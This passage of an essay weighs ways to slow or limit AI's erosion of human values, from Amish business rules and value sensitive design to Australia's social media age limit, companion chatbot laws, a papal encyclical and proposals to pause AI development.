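Amish leaders can also stop a successful business from pushing out others. MIT Technology Review reports that bishops limit company size, so most Amish shops have ten or fewer employees, and that they often make owners sell businesses that outgrow the limit. Profits often go into cheap loans within the community. Ordinary markets have no comparable limit on company size that would slow value erosion.

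The Amish also depend on people who live differently. They can watch outsiders try a technology first, but if every country waited for another to go first, nobody would learn anything. They live inside a large state that protects their land, so they don't have to match its rivals' armies themselves. A country that rejected a military technology would have no such protection, as Tokugawa Japan found.

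Even with these advantages, competition still influences Amish decisions about technology. CSPO describes how Amish carpentry shops could no longer compete as outside shops industrialized. Churches allowed air-powered tools because members would have had to work for outsiders if the shops closed. In Ems's *Amish Workarounds*, business owners in Indiana report struggling to balance their finances with family, community and religious values. One furniture maker she met, Daniel, nearly lost touch with his customers when they began ordering online. He now uses a service that turns their emails into faxes. The service is slow, but people who want Amish furniture are probably more willing to wait than most customers.

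### Consulting the people a design affects

A company can ask better questions about its own product, even though it can't make its competitors wait. Batya Friedman, a professor at the University of Washington, developed value sensitive design as a way to ask those questions while a product is being designed. Designers identify the people who will use the product and the people it will affect who won't use it, then take both groups' views into account. For an AI assistant, the second group would include people whose relatives used to phone them for help and now ask the assistant instead.

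In StarTalk's *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*, Friedman describes a project with the courts of Washington State. A committee had updated the principles that govern technology in the courts, but worried that it hadn't heard from enough kinds of people. Friedman's lab showed the draft to panels of former prisoners, immigrants, rural residents and court administrators. Some panelists said that if they were going to be denied parole and miss a child's birthday, they wanted a human being to look them in the eye and tell them. The committee added principles on human touch and on language, and the state's Supreme Court approved them. Friedman says many other states use the principles as a model.

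This is a real change to official policy, made at the request of people courts seldom consult. But the panels saw a nearly finished draft, so it was easier for them to improve it than to question whether the courts needed the technology. Researchers would also have to examine actual parole decisions to learn whether more prisoners now hear the outcome from a person.

The program's host, Neil deGrasse Tyson, asked what would have happened 170 years earlier in the American South, where the prevailing ethics might have led inventors to get more work out of enslaved people. Friedman answered that the people doing the work would count as stakeholders too, and that everyone's views should carry equal power. This would have benefited the women who did most of the helping on the old street. But consultation doesn't settle what to do when 60 residents love a custom and 40 hate it. Friedman deliberately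 leaves the choice of ethical theory open. She prefers to treat such conflicts as "tensions" and look for designs that ease them, though sometimes no such design may exist.

She also thinks designers remain responsible after release, because people will use a product in ways nobody expected. Browser cookies, for example, began as small pieces of data that helped with debugging. When losses are slow, this responsibility matters more than the panels, since a ten-year-old can't tell a designer what she will enjoy at eighteen. Meeting it also costs more. A company that keeps studying its tutor for eight years, and removes a popular feature that turns out to dull pupils' curiosity, may lose schools to a competitor that doesn't.

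### Australia's minimum age for social media

A law can remove that disadvantage by applying to every company in a market. The Australian parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act on November 29, 2024. Since December 10, 2025, the Act has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. It does not penalize children or parents. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) lists ten platforms covered by the law, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and gives the maximum fine as A$50 million.

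Legislators acted on disputed evidence. *Debate*, a commentary on the law, notes that studies find only weak and inconsistent links between social media and poor mental health, and that nobody has established which causes which. For *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 365 young Australians in the weeks before the limit began. Those who started using social media younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, but age of first use accounted for only about 5 percent of the differences in anxiety and 3 percent of those in depression.

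The eSafety Commissioner, the regulator responsible for the law, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 and their parents just before the limit began and again about three months later. These are the main changes in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026):

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who say most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
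| Children who say kids without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Most children who had an account before the limit still had one. About half of those who kept an account said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents and found more than 85 percent of those under 16 still using restricted platforms.

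The two results are compatible because the Newcastle researchers counted use of any kind and had no participants under 12. The law restricts accounts, but a child can watch many videos without one or borrow a brother's. Before the limit began, 34 percent of the young users in Bilston and colleagues' survey planned to carry on without an account, and another 35 percent planned to find a way to keep using one.

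In eSafety's survey, the answers about other people are the most interesting for understanding value loss. Many parents allow social media because they don't want their child to be the only one without it. If fewer children think everyone else is on it, staying off becomes easier, even in families that no platform has asked about age. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government compares the limit to a minimum drinking age, with a similar idea in mind. Teenagers still drink, but few parents feel obliged to buy alcohol for a 13-year-old.

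Despite these changed beliefs, most children have so far reported little or no change in their offline activities or well-being, and they used messaging services and online games more often than before. The survey has no comparison group of similar children without the limit. eSafety plans further surveys up to two years after the limit began, and the law requires an independent review. Because eSafety also questioned families beforehand, later researchers won't have to rely on people's memories of that time.

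### Laws on companion chatbots

Legislators moved faster on companion chatbots, which had been popular for only a few years. New York's law, which took effect on November 5, 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human and to repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Companies must also have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

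California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 1, 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that the chatbot is artificial. Companies must also publish their procedures for preventing conversations that encourage suicide. When they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue.

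In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children. All these rules deal mainly with deception and acute danger, which legislators can describe and courts can recognize. They do much less to protect friendship. A boy who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening instead of seeing his friends might never get a three-hour reminder, and he already knows the chatbot is a machine.

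The rules also miss products that displace time with other people without offering companionship themselves, as general AI assistants seem to have done in Zhao and colleagues' trial. There is little evidence yet on whether the laws achieve even their own aims. Companies in California don't have to start reporting until July 2027, and they will report how often they referred users to crisis services, not whether those users see their friends.

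### Pope Leo XIV and the lack of institutions

National laws apply only within a country's borders, and Pope Leo XIV has argued for institutions that work across them. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), a formal letter of papal teaching, addresses the protection of the human person in an age of AI. He dated it May 15, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers.

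In paragraph 99 of the encyclical, the pope writes that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and "do not mature through relationships", so they don't know from within what love, work or friendship mean. If he is right, the machines that Omohundro hoped to raise inside human culture could at most learn to describe its values. Either way, people would still have to decide where to use the machines, and the pope says they are responsible for guiding, changing and sometimes rejecting particular uses. He also treats access to the benefits of innovation, such as medical care and knowledge, as a matter of justice, so the encyclical is not a general argument for going slowly.

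On October 30, 2026, the pope told AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican that people already know many of the ethical principles that should guide AI, and that "what we currently need are institutions capable of putting these principles into practice". He called this perhaps the most urgent challenge, and asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear ways to hold people accountable. He also warned that people who see AI only as a race to win may forget those left behind. The address was published as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, and Marcus's *Report from the Vatican* (2026) prints the English text. The Associated Press report, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), led with the need for institutions.

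Omohundro argues convincingly that governments should ban autonomous weapons. The principle that no machine should choose to kill a person is clear enough, and governments mainly lack an agreement and a way to enforce it. Value loss is harder to prevent because people haven't settled what to protect. Before an international body could enforce a rule about AI tutors, for example, somebody would have to find out how the tutors affect pupils and whether those effects matter. This is why Omohundro put inquiry into values on his list.

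The pope can't regulate companies, but his letters can encourage others to build institutions. Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical helped inspire Catholic trade unions in several European countries.

### Slowing down to reflect

A pause would ease the Collingridge dilemma by giving people time to study a technology before they depend on it. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, and in February 1975 participants at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules. But only a limited number of laboratories could do this work, and hardly any companies depended on it. The organizers also focused on safety and set aside wider ethical questions.

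Competition gives AI developers a strong reason to keep going, because a developer that pauses alone could fall behind the others. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced such a pause. A general pause would need an agreement among the leading developers or their governments, and some way to check that everyone was keeping it.

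The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a much longer delay in *The Precipice* (2020). He thinks humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophes that could end its future, then spend as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. He calls this second stage the long reflection. People could go on living ordinary lives during it. They would need to become confident about the broad direction before each major step, but they wouldn't have to answer every question.

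Ord thinks humanity would lose little by waiting. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach, but a year's delay loses only about one part in five billion of what people could otherwise reach. Bostrom similarly argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if the aim is to maximize total well-being, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

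In response to the idea of a long reflection, the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that only a powerful world government could stop everybody from making irreversible changes, and that such a government might never give up its power. He also expected the long discussion to make people's opinions more alike. The fourth step of Omohundro's argument adds another difficulty, because if friendship or the love of learning declined during the reflection, the generation that finally judged their worth would have little experience of them. A long reflection would have to keep valuable practices alive in enough places for people to know what they were judging, as the navigators of Satawal kept traditional navigation alive for Hawaii.

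Bostrom's calculation also gives great weight to people who might live in the distant future, while people alive now pay for the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system would save 100,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. A two-year pause would cost 200,000 lives. If it lowered the chance of some permanent loss by one percentage point, it would be worthwhile only if that loss was as bad as 20 million deaths:

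200,000 / 0.01 = 20,000,000

If the pause lowered the chance by ten points, the figure would fall to 2 million. If people only used the two years to get used to the technology, the pause would lead to just as many deaths and prevent nothing. Few people would claim that losing the love of hard problems is as bad as millions of deaths, so value loss alone is a weak reason to stop AI research in general.

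The risk of mismanagement is a better reason to slow particular products than to slow AI development as a whole, and Pei Wang's preference for free research and slow deployment would allow this. Delaying AI tutors in schools wouldn't delay a cancer drug or require a treaty. A ministry of education could choose by lottery which districts get the tutor first and let the others follow over ten years. Neighboring schools would mostly start at the same time, so few would lose pupils by waiting. Researchers could also compare districts with and without the tutor, which a quick rollout would prevent. If the tutor proved harmless, pupils in the last districts would have missed years of useful help.
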